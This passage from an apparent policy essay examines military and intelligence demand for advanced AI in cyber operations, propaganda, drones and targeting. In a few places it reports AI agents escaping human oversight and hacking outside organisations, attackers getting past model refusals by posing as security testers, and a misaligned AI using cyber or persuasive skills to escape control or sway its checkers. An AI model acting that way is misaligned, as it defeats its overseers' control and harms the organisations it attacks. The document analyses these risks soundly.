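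The lead is also hard to keep. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models on AISI's cyber tests by six to ten months. AISI later found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

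Task length measures skill at separate problems, while a real intrusion requires many steps in the right order. To test this, AISI built two simulated networks, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model used while it worked added roughly the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. A state can therefore get more out of a model it already has by giving it more computing power, so the demand extends to chips as well as models.

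AISI's simulated networks lack security measures that a real target would have, so a model that gets through one might still fail against an alert defender. Mythos and GPT-5.5 are also no longer the newest models. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 by June 2026, so the figures are a better guide to the trend than to current ability.

### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA's use of a model that its own department had rejected is the clearest sign of demand for the most advanced models. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which moved in February 2026 to cut off Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use. In April, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the agency was using Mythos Preview anyway. By June, about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to help it use the model, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised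 by Small Wars Journal (2026). It was still unconfirmed whether the NSA was using Mythos for attacks.

In August 2026 the New York Times reported, citing current and former officials, that the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. According to the report, the agency was using the model to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It was also testing whether the model could get into highly protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government told the newspaper that giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

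The phrase comes from arms control and assumes that a rival has, or soon will have, something comparable. The anonymous official offered no evidence about what rivals had. The agency's behaviour is more convincing than the quotation, because using Mythos obviously risked embarrassing the Pentagon, which was telling a court that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk while one of its own agencies relied on Anthropic's best model.

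Still, the demand had limits. In June the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic for national security reasons, which forced the company to pull back the release of Mythos 5. Defense One reported that some NSA analysts then lost access to it, although the agency may have kept earlier versions. A government that saw any gap in access as disarmament would have taken more care to avoid this one. But the episode may have been a blunder rather than a considered choice, since the administration reversed its ban on foreign users two weeks later.

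### Agents in Army Cyber Command and NATO

Other organisations have been less committed to the most advanced models. US Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, set up a small team called Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents for its various jobs. By August it had 17 groups of agents searching the Pentagon's network for intruders every day. In October Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said the task force had "mapped out" an entire network protection team made up of agents. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes how the agents train in an isolated copy of a network before people let them into the real one.

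Eubank also said that the command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most advanced ones that companies sell. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026) reports that this was partly because companies charge for each token, a fragment of text about three-quarters of a word long, which would make agents that run all day too expensive. Eubank was also worried about the lack of rules for governing AI. This is good evidence that cyber conflict doesn't lead every military user to seek the best model, since a cheaper one may be enough for routine patrols of a network.

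The commander's stated motive was still competitive. He wanted the Army to "stay ahead of everybody else" and thought agents were the fastest way to add to his workforce. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) found former military leaders and industry figures worried less about which models the United States had than about how quickly its forces could use them. One of them, the retired general Lori Reynolds, expected AI to strain the American strategy of constantly engaging hostile hackers abroad, which planners designed for a few skilled adversaries. If AI lets many more groups attack at that level, people alone can't keep up.

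NATO has gone directly to a leading AI company for help with cyber defense. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from November 2026, announced that the alliance's communications agency had access to OpenAI's advanced cybersecurity models. NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, on the order of 200 billion words. That figure includes the text the models read as well as what they wrote, and an agent may read the same file many times, so it measures how heavily NATO used the models, not what it gained. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reported that NATO operators had also built and deployed their own agents in an exercise that month.

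These cases suggest that demand for the most advanced models is strongest in the search for undiscovered flaws, because a second-best model may find nothing. Such a model may be good enough for routine monitoring.

### Could AI help defenders more?

There is a serious argument that AI will make cyberspace safer. It depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes it easier and cheaper to attack or to defend. If AI favours defenders, each improvement should make states less afraid of one another and reduce the pressure to race.

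Defenders have several advantages. They own the software, so they can give an AI the full source code and let it search without hiding its activity, while an attacker has to work from outside without raising an alarm. A false report takes up a few minutes of a defender's time, but an attacker who tries a password that doesn't work could be detected. A flaw also stays fixed for everyone who installs the repair. And developers can give defenders access to a model before anyone else. Anthropic began doing this with Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which it later expanded to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

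Early results are encouraging. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers of the affected software confirmed 95% of the AI-flagged issues they assessed. This suggests that defenders need not waste much time on false alarms, although the figure excludes issues not yet assessed, and confirmed flaws still have to be repaired. Senior NSA officials likewise argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos.

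The difficulty is the time between finding a flaw and installing the repair everywhere. Consider a single flaw that attackers and defenders are both looking for. Attackers find it at an average rate of a per day and defenders at a rate of d. Once defenders find it, they need T days to write the repair and install it. The attackers fail only if the defenders find the flaw first, which has probability d/(a + d), and the attackers then do not find it during the next T days, which has probability e^(−aT). So the chance that attackers find it while it still works is

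P = 1 − [d/(a + d)] · e^(−aT)

With some invented numbers, the formula gives:

| Average time for attackers to find the flaw | Average time for defenders to find it | Time to install the repair | Chance that attackers find it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 100 days | 30 days | 63% |
| 10 days | 10 days | 30 days | 98% |
| 10 days | 10 days | 3 days | 63% |
| 100 days | 10 days | 30 days | 33% |
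| 100 days | 10 days | 3 days | 12% |

AI favours the attacker if it makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws but doesn't speed up repairs (second row). If repairs speed up as much as the search, the balance stays the same. Defenders gain a great deal when only they have the better model (last two rows), but only until attackers get a comparable one. That might take about five months if open-weight models stay that far behind.

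AI can help to write and test repairs for software flaws, and OpenAI offers its models for this. Installing the repairs is often slower, because someone may have to shut down a power station's control system or find every old computer in a ministry. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs advises organisations to focus their limited staff on the flaws that attackers are exploiting, and to make faster repair and recovery their main goal.

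The formula leaves out attacks that don't need an unknown flaw. In both the 2025 and 2026 campaigns, attackers used passwords they had stolen. The formula also considers only one flaw at a time. If a program never changed, defenders might eventually find nearly every flaw in it while attackers ran out of new ones. But organisations keep adding software, which brings new flaws.

Measurements don't yet show whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The AISI and Lyptus studies test attack, so they show that attackers are improving but not whether defenders are improving faster. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that leading models could change the cyber threat within months, and expected both attackers and defenders to speed up.

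Even a clear advantage for defenders might not reduce the demand for advanced AI. In the table, a defender who gets a better model than its attackers cuts their chance of success from 63% to 33%, so defenders have a strong reason to want one. The demand would fall only if an adequate model found almost everything worth finding, so that a better one added little. A defensive advantage could still reduce the fear behind the demand. A government whose networks were hard to break into would have less to lose from falling a few months behind, and less to gain from attacking first. But its rivals would see it acquiring a model that could also attack them.

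### Does the demand also favour less safety?

Scharre's point that militaries want robust equipment also applies to cyber agents. An Army official named Sok, quoted by DefenseScoop, warned that vulnerable agents on a network would make matters worse, since an adversary could attack them. Competition should help to fix faults such as making up passwords or misidentifying intruders, because these faults make agents less effective at attack or defense.

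Developers train their models to refuse to help with attacks. The attackers of 2025 got around this by posing as employees of security firms running defensive tests. A government that wants a model for attacking foreign networks will want one that doesn't refuse, and it can ask the developer for one instead of tricking the model. Such a model does what its user intends, so it isn't misaligned, but it lacks a safeguard against misuse by anyone who steals it.

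The demand for speed most directly affects human approval. In August 2026 Eubank said that people were responsible for all risk and that his command had not let any agent take risks on its own behalf. By October he was describing how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" as agents learned. Breaking Defense reported that, after an exercise with industry, he told reporters his command's biggest lesson was the need to decide how much risk to accept when using agents. The Army's Project Griffin is meant to let agents respond to intruders together with a human operator and "perhaps in the future even autonomously", said Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, in remarks quoted by AFCEA, a military communications association. Pugh added that this raised policy and legal questions.

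Loosening the limits on agents may be reasonable. Armies give human recruits more freedom as they prove themselves, and Eubank said that none of his command's agents had yet strayed, though the public has only the command's word for this. It matters whether commanders loosen the limits because the agents have proved reliable or because attackers have become faster. An agent's good record in slow, supervised work is weak evidence of how it will behave at full speed without supervision, but commanders under attack may not be able to wait for better evidence.

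Demand for cyber capability also creates a danger that more careful supervision would only partly remove. The skills that make a model useful in cyber conflict, such as getting into other computers and going unnoticed, are the ones an AI would need to escape control. A misaligned model without those skills can't copy itself onto a server it has no access to. Demand for them therefore makes any alignment failure more serious, even if developers work as hard on alignment as they otherwise would. Lawrence notes in connection with the Army's programme that agents from leading companies have already escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations.

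Fear of these abilities has also led to more oversight. The New York Times reported that Mythos alarmed the Trump administration, which had previously taken a hands-off approach to AI. In August 2026, officials told the largest developers that the government would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to break into classified American systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The review exempts open models, including many Chinese ones, and one executive objected that these can be just as dangerous. The review also focuses on what people could do with a model, so a model could pass it and still act against its operators' intentions.

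## How information warfare adds to the pressure

Information warfare probably adds less than cyber conflict to the demand for the most advanced AI, because a second-rate model can still produce a readable propaganda article but may not find a flaw for a hacker to exploit. Information warfare does give armed forces more uses for AI, and it makes their rivals' strength harder to judge.

### How three powers define it

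The US government has no official definition of information warfare. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), some Pentagon doctrine applies the term to any use of information to gain a competitive advantage, while some limits it to certain military operations. The Pentagon once grouped hacking with psychological operations, deception, secrecy and electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radios and radar. It gave hacking a separate doctrine after creating US Cyber Command. Critics worry that this split makes it harder for closely related forces to work together, and some of the armed services have begun to reunite them.

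Russian military theorists generally avoid the word "cyber" and treat hacking as one part of a wider "information confrontation", according to CNA, an American research organisation. Vidal (2023) explains in *Enemy at the Gates* that this confrontation has technical and psychological sides, both of which target the enemy's perception. A jammed radio and a forged order can serve the same purpose if each leads a commander to retreat. The idea draws heavily on "reflexive control", a Soviet theory about feeding an opponent false information so that he makes the decision you want.

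Russia's history also helps explain why its strategists join the two sides. Many of them believe that American subversion helped destroy the Soviet Union without a battle. Their fear grew when protesters used social media in uprisings in eastern Europe and the Arab world. Vidal suggests that the strategists may also assume the United States would use its capabilities the way they would.

Chinese doctrine is similar. The armed forces plan "cognitive domain operations" to shape what an adversary thinks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Cognitive Domain Operations* places these under psychological warfare, which is part of the Chinese military's concept of information operations. Chinese doctrine also combines hacking with electronic attack. As in Russia, fear played a part. The military worried about China's own vulnerability for several years before it developed offensive plans.

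American law bars the Pentagon from spreading propaganda at home, while the Russian and Chinese governments treat control over what their citizens read as part of national security. A foreign chatbot that becomes popular in Russia could therefore look like a threat to the Russian government, even if the company behind it has only commercial aims. This gives both governments a reason besides weapons to worry about American progress in AI.

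### From cheaper propaganda to fewer restrictions

AI's clearest effect is to make propaganda cheaper. A Russian agency that wants to reach readers in Argentina no longer needs a staff of Spanish writers, because a language model can translate one draft and adapt it for students, farmers and pensioners. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with people who counter propaganda in Taiwan, and with both producers and opponents of it in India. It found that AI helped mainly by making work across languages and formats more efficient, and by helping propaganda evade detection. Deception was not the main reason for using AI, and Indian producers often made their use of it obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

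Cheaper propaganda gives each side more reason to fear the other's reach, and defence ministries respond by seeking tools of their own. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a US Special Operations Command plan to use AI to "influence foreign target audiences" and "suppress dissenting arguments". The command wanted teams of specialised AI agents to scale up its operations. Another American special operations unit put AI-generated internet users on a wish list. Harrison Dupré's *The Pentagon Wants to Flood Social Media With Fake AI People* quotes a warning that this would "only embolden other militaries or adversaries to do the same", another instance of the security dilemma. The unit may never get what it listed, however.

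Defensive spending can add to the demand. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) urges cyber defence units to learn to recognise the traces that image generators leave. If they succeed, propagandists will want generators that leave fewer traces.

In the last step, demand lowers safety because restrictions on models start to look like a handicap. An officer who believes that a rival's model will write any lie on request may see his own model's refusals as a self-imposed disadvantage. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of language models for military use, measures how often a model refuses questions that are valid under military doctrine and treats these refusals as a sign of "over-alignment". Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of words such as "engage" and "hostile intent". The complaint is fair, since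 a model that can't discuss the rules of engagement can't help anyone follow them. But it concerns lawful combat, and it is not evidence that any developer has loosened its rules on deception.

So far, states have little need to ask for looser rules, because they can choose another model. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write posts supporting real claims from outlets linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. It scored each model on how often it avoided repeating a claim at full strength or making it worse. Scores ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Model size did not explain the difference. Propagandists already use models from more than one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed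 to a group that OpenAI had caught using its own models the year before.

The same test suggests that a state that cares enough about political speech can get developers to change their models. When the claims were well founded but critical of China, all but one of the Chinese models complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often than they did for comparable harmless claims. The most likely explanation is domestic censorship rather than competition with a rival.

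### How far the exposed campaigns reached

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local employees wrote much of its published research themselves, apparently without knowing who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of their claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

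An Iranian influence campaign invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The campaign's social media comments drew few likes, views or replies. The campaign posted more after war broke out in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), so conflict seems to increase the use of AI tools.

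In both campaigns, the widest reach seems to have come from an old method, placing false stories in established media. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found these stories had a wider audience than fake social media accounts. The people behind the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI concluded that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) had similarly found that the company's services had not significantly increased such campaigns' audiences.

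These cases may understate what AI can do, because the most successful campaigns may have gone undetected. Likes and views are also a poor measure of propaganda aimed at machines. Quelle and colleagues describe the Moscow-based Pravda network, whose roughly 150 sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some researchers suspect the network was meant to get its claims into chatbots' training data and answers. If that works, the claims could reach many people through chatbots even if no one reads the articles.

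### What persuasion experiments found

AI can be very persuasive in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations in which an AI or a human tried to change someone's mind. AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than elite debaters who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. But when the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage came from delivering a lot of information quickly. In the first experiment, the AI averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters.

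AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults. In the second, a short conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The participants were paid to take part, and the researchers thought the main obstacle outside an experiment would be getting people to engage at all.

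In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use for their own purposes. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

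The hidden persuasion failed largely because the subject seldom came up. Although the group had 92,308 conversations with the chatbot, 40% of its members never had one that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. A foreign government would usually have a harder task, since it doesn't control the chatbots its targets use. But a government that did control a popular chatbot could reach a whole electorate, and a shift of one percentage point can decide a close election.

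### Does propaganda need the best model?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. It estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power made it 1.59 points more persuasive. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added about 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive, and required no extra training. After the researchers tuned it for persuasion, a small open model that could run on a laptop was about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

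For a model that shifts opinion by 10 points, a gain of 1.59 points is an improvement of about 16%. A propagandist could get the same total effect by reaching 16% more people, which would probably cost far less than developing a new model. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) likewise found that small models on ordinary hardware can produce steady output in a consistent voice. So the evidence mostly shows wider use of existing tools, and little pressure on developers to build more advanced ones. The strongest exception would be the agents that Special Operations Command wanted, because running dozens of fake people for months takes far more planning and memory than writing a post.

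Demand for persuasion could make models less safe even if it doesn't make them more advanced. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A defence ministry that tunes a model to win arguments may therefore get one that misleads people more often, even if the ministry doesn't ask for lies. Persuasive skill would also help a misaligned AI influence the people checking its work. But advertisers and political campaigns want persuasive models too, so developers would face some of this pressure in peacetime.

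### False pictures of a rival's strength

Propaganda can also make states hurry by misleading them about each other. Quelle and colleagues note that Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and videos that exaggerated Iran's military capabilities during its conflict with the United States and Israel. Such exaggeration is much older than AI. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles, and many American politicians came to believe that the Soviet Union was well ahead. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States had more long-range missiles, but by then it had ordered a larger force.

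A lead in AI is hard to check. Rendall and colleagues note that tests of AI's abilities are imprecise, and warn that large-scale deception and propaganda could make leaders' estimates less accurate. For example, a forged memo might describe a secret Chinese model that was doing most of a laboratory's research. American analysts could test every model China had released and still be unable to rule out the secret one.

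Armstrong and colleagues' race model shows how misleading a team about its lead could affect safety. Among fully hostile teams, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5 and faces a 50% chance of disaster. If propaganda convinces it that its lead is only 0.2, it cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If a rival hides its strength, the leader takes more precautions but may then lose to a less careful team.

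Rendall and colleagues present this as a future danger, and the Iranian images are only weak evidence for it, since intelligence agencies have better sources than social media. Governments may also overestimate a rival's AI even without forged evidence. Easy forgery could do more harm by making true evidence less convincing, which would weaken the trust needed to cooperate in a stag hunt. For example, a video of idle computers in a rival's data centre would do little to reassure a government if anyone could generate one in a minute.

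## Why drones and reconnaissance are losing their human operators

Armed forces are handing control of drones to software mainly because an enemy can jam the radio link between a pilot and an aircraft. In reconnaissance, they are turning to software because cameras and other sensors record far more than analysts can review. The war in Ukraine has increased both pressures. It is less clear that they push anyone to develop advanced AI, because the software that steers a drone is usually small, cheap and good at only one task.

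### How jamming pushes the pilot out

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, typically a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. Its camera sends video by radio to a pilot in goggles, who steers the drone into the target. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies until the picture breaks up or the commands stop arriving. The link also tends to fail when the drone drops behind trees or a hill just before impact. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team until early 2025, wrote that standard FPV drones were "highly susceptible to electronic-warfare jamming". He ended his deployment "a bit disillusioned", according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026).

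One answer to jamming is to replace the radio link with a glass fibre that unwinds from a spool as the drone flies. Jammers can't reach a signal inside the cable, and these drones have a range of up to 30 km, according to Sass in *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that Ukraine's procurement agency delivered 374,000 of them in 2025 and almost as many again by April 2026. They make up 30 to 50% of the FPV drones in some Russian units, against about 15% for Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. But the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and every drone still needs its own pilot.

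Another answer to jamming is to let the pilot choose the target but leave the final approach to the drone. The pilot marks a truck on the screen, and a small onboard computer follows it from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. Jamming in the last few hundred metres then makes little difference. Russia's Tyuvik drone works roughly this way, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Its developers say it can strike on its own once an operator has picked the target.

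*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the American think tank CSIS, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, one hit takes an average of 1.3 drones instead of nearly seven. Autonomous navigation also shortens training from many hours of flying to between half an hour and a day. These figures may overstate the benefits, though even half the improvement would be worth having. The study relies on interviews with officers, officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the software, and Ukrainian forces expected such drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point.

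Software is next taking over the pilot's job of spotting targets. Developers train it on labelled combat footage until it can recognise a tank or a gun without help, sometimes under camouflage that would fool a tired soldier. CSIS found that the software's range had grown from 300 metres to about 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in good conditions. In one trial, a Ukrainian interceptor shot down a Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design, with software handling 95% of the process from launch to impact. As the title of Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* indicates, the person's remaining part was a single click. As with Anthropic's estimate of how much hacking work its AI did, the percentage doesn't reliably show who was in charge, because the other 5% can include the decision to attack.

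Once a drone can fly, search and aim on its own, its operator has little to do for most of the flight and could supervise several at once. That appeals to Ukraine, which is short of soldiers. In April 2026 it aimed to build more than 7 million drones that year, or about 19,000 a day (Wall, 2026, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*). If each one needed a pilot for half an hour, a day's output would take about 9,600 hours of piloting. A true swarm, in which the drones share what they see and divide the targets among themselves, would save even more labour. CSIS found only small experiments with swarms in early 2025. Other armed forces want them too, and the Pentagon has a project named Swarm Forge.

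Jamming also creates pressure to remove human approval, because a person can't approve a strike over a dead link. It can stop a drone that needs last-moment approval almost as easily as one that a pilot flies remotely. Commanders can get around this by giving approval before launch, for example by telling a drone to attack any tank in a certain valley. But they are then approving a type of target and a place without knowing what the drone will find there. The drone might mistake a farmer's tractor that enters the valley ten minutes later for a tank.

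### How far Ukraine and Russia have gone

Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and more than 4 million in 2025, and later raised its 2026 goal to 10 million, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*. Their use has also grown. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026) reports 819,737 successful strikes confirmed by video in 2025, or about 2,200 a day. Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (2026) reports that the defence ministry counted more than a million targets between the start of 2026 and 17 July, or about 5,000 a day. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in September that drones accounted for over 95% of strikes, according to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. All these figures come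 from Ukraine, which has reason to publicise its successes.

Few of these drones could guide themselves at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the number it built that year. A comparable figure for 2026 is hard to find. According to Hunder in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, pilots still flew most drones in June 2026, although a month later Trench Art reported heavy attacks by autonomous drones on Russian supply lines. So autonomy was not yet normal after more than four years of full-scale war with intense jamming. This is partly because fibre-optic cable solves much of the jamming problem without AI, and an army that needs millions of drones will often choose the cheaper fix.

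Observers disagree about whether either side has fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The Pentagon defines one as a system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia's V2U drone probably qualifies. Ukrainian engineers who took apart captured V2Us found enough computing power to run AI software but no communications equipment that would let an operator control them. In combat, the drones chose targets independently, and groups of them coordinated using visual markings.

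Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached the opposite conclusion after more than a dozen interviews. The two accounts may disagree partly about how well a weapon must work before it counts as autonomous. A drone that attacks the first thing resembling a truck meets the Pentagon's definition even if it is often wrong. More recent evidence also supports CSIS's conclusion. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike a target without an operator.

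Russia's conduct is some evidence that war makes armed forces accept less safety. CSIS found that Russia kept using and revising the V2U despite the civilian casualties it caused. Kryzhanivska reports that analysts warned Russia was sending jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. If the analysts are right, Russia is doing some of the testing in combat that a careful developer would finish beforehand. But Russian forces have also killed many civilians with weapons under direct human control, so their tolerance for a drone's mistakes may come less from fear of falling behind than from how little they value civilian lives.

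Ukraine has been more cautious. Its forces keep a person responsible for each decision to attack, and BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* found developers wary of defences that rely entirely on AI. This restraint is mostly a matter of practice rather than law, since Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon in early 2025. It may not last if people become the slowest part of the system. Danylo Tsvok, who leads the defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that AI could eventually make decisions faster than people can. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will override human judgements about proportionate force and the protection of civilians.

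### More video than anyone can watch

By 2024 Ukraine had collected 228 years' worth of drone video, or about 2 million hours, according to Forces News' *Ukraine winning AI drones race*. A thousand analysts watching eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need a year to see all of it once. Most of the footage shows empty fields, and someone has to find the few seconds that show a gun firing from a tree line, and do so before the gun moves.

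AI first filters the reconnaissance data. One program marks vehicles in video, another picks out the sound of an aircraft engine, and a third searches intercepted messages for place names. CSIS describes Ukrainian tools such as the acoustic network Zvook and the text analyser Griselda, and estimates that AI replaces 99% of human labour in sound and text analysis. Other software then combines reports about the same place. A heat signature, a radio signal and a message about "the guns by the mill" may together reveal an artillery battery that none would reveal alone. Finally, the system puts the possible target on a map, ranks it against others and may suggest a weapon, but an officer has to decide whether to strike.

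The best-known system is the Pentagon's Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video and grew into a tool for managing the whole targeting process. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, found that an Army unit using Maven in exercises could match the targeting work of a headquarters in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of 2,000. Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that AI had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. One targeting officer told her he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to as little as 45 seconds.

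Maven was worse than people at recognising objects. By Manson's account, soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling below 30% in snow. Both the software and the data have had time to improve since then. But commanders might accept even a less accurate system if it can process far more video. With a hundred times as much video, it will find more tanks than the soldiers do, though it will also mistake more objects for tanks.

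When real targets are rare, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose software examines 100,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are military. If it recognises 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones, it will propose 900 real targets and 990 false ones, so more than half of its list will be wrong. People have to catch those errors, and the more targets the software proposes, the less time they have for each.

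Gaza is the most thoroughly documented wartime case. *"Lavender"*, Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the main check was often that the person was a man. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The army had checked a sample and found that the system was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean that around 3,700 people didn't belong on the list. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources.

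This case supports the claim that AI can reduce human review to a formality, but it is poor evidence that an AI race is the cause. Hamas had no similar system for Israel to outpace. By the officers' account, their commanders' demand for more targets was enough to shorten the reviews. In Ukraine the rivalry is more direct. Tsvok told the Associated Press that "we need to be faster than the enemy in decision-making" and called AI a matter of survival, according to NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*. Hunder reports that a Ukrainian air defence commander was also concerned that AI could greatly reduce the time Russia needs to plan each drone and missile attack on a city.

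### The search for submarines and mobile launchers

Better reconnaissance could be most dangerous if it threatened a country's nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers deter attack by making sure some of their weapons would survive it. They hide missiles in submarines or on mobile trucks, so an enemy who strikes first must still expect to lose its own cities. Rendall and colleagues note the fear that AI could find these weapons. It might combine faint sounds from thousands of underwater microphones with satellite images that no analyst has time to study. A state that could locate every submarine and launcher at once might believe it could win a nuclear war, and its rival would know this.

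James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks that countermeasures would defeat such an attempt. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and intends the argument to apply to everything from current models to superintelligence. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stores of weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned. Nobody can rehearse the operation against the real enemy, so even a superintelligent AI would have no test data from which to estimate its chance of success.

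Destroying every weapon in a large arsenal requires near-certain success against each one. If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 90%, it would need about a 99.9% chance against each weapon. Against ten weapons, a 99% chance against each would be enough. Fearon limits his conclusion to states with "well-postured nuclear forces", and better sensors threaten a country with a handful of launchers more than they threaten Russia or the United States.

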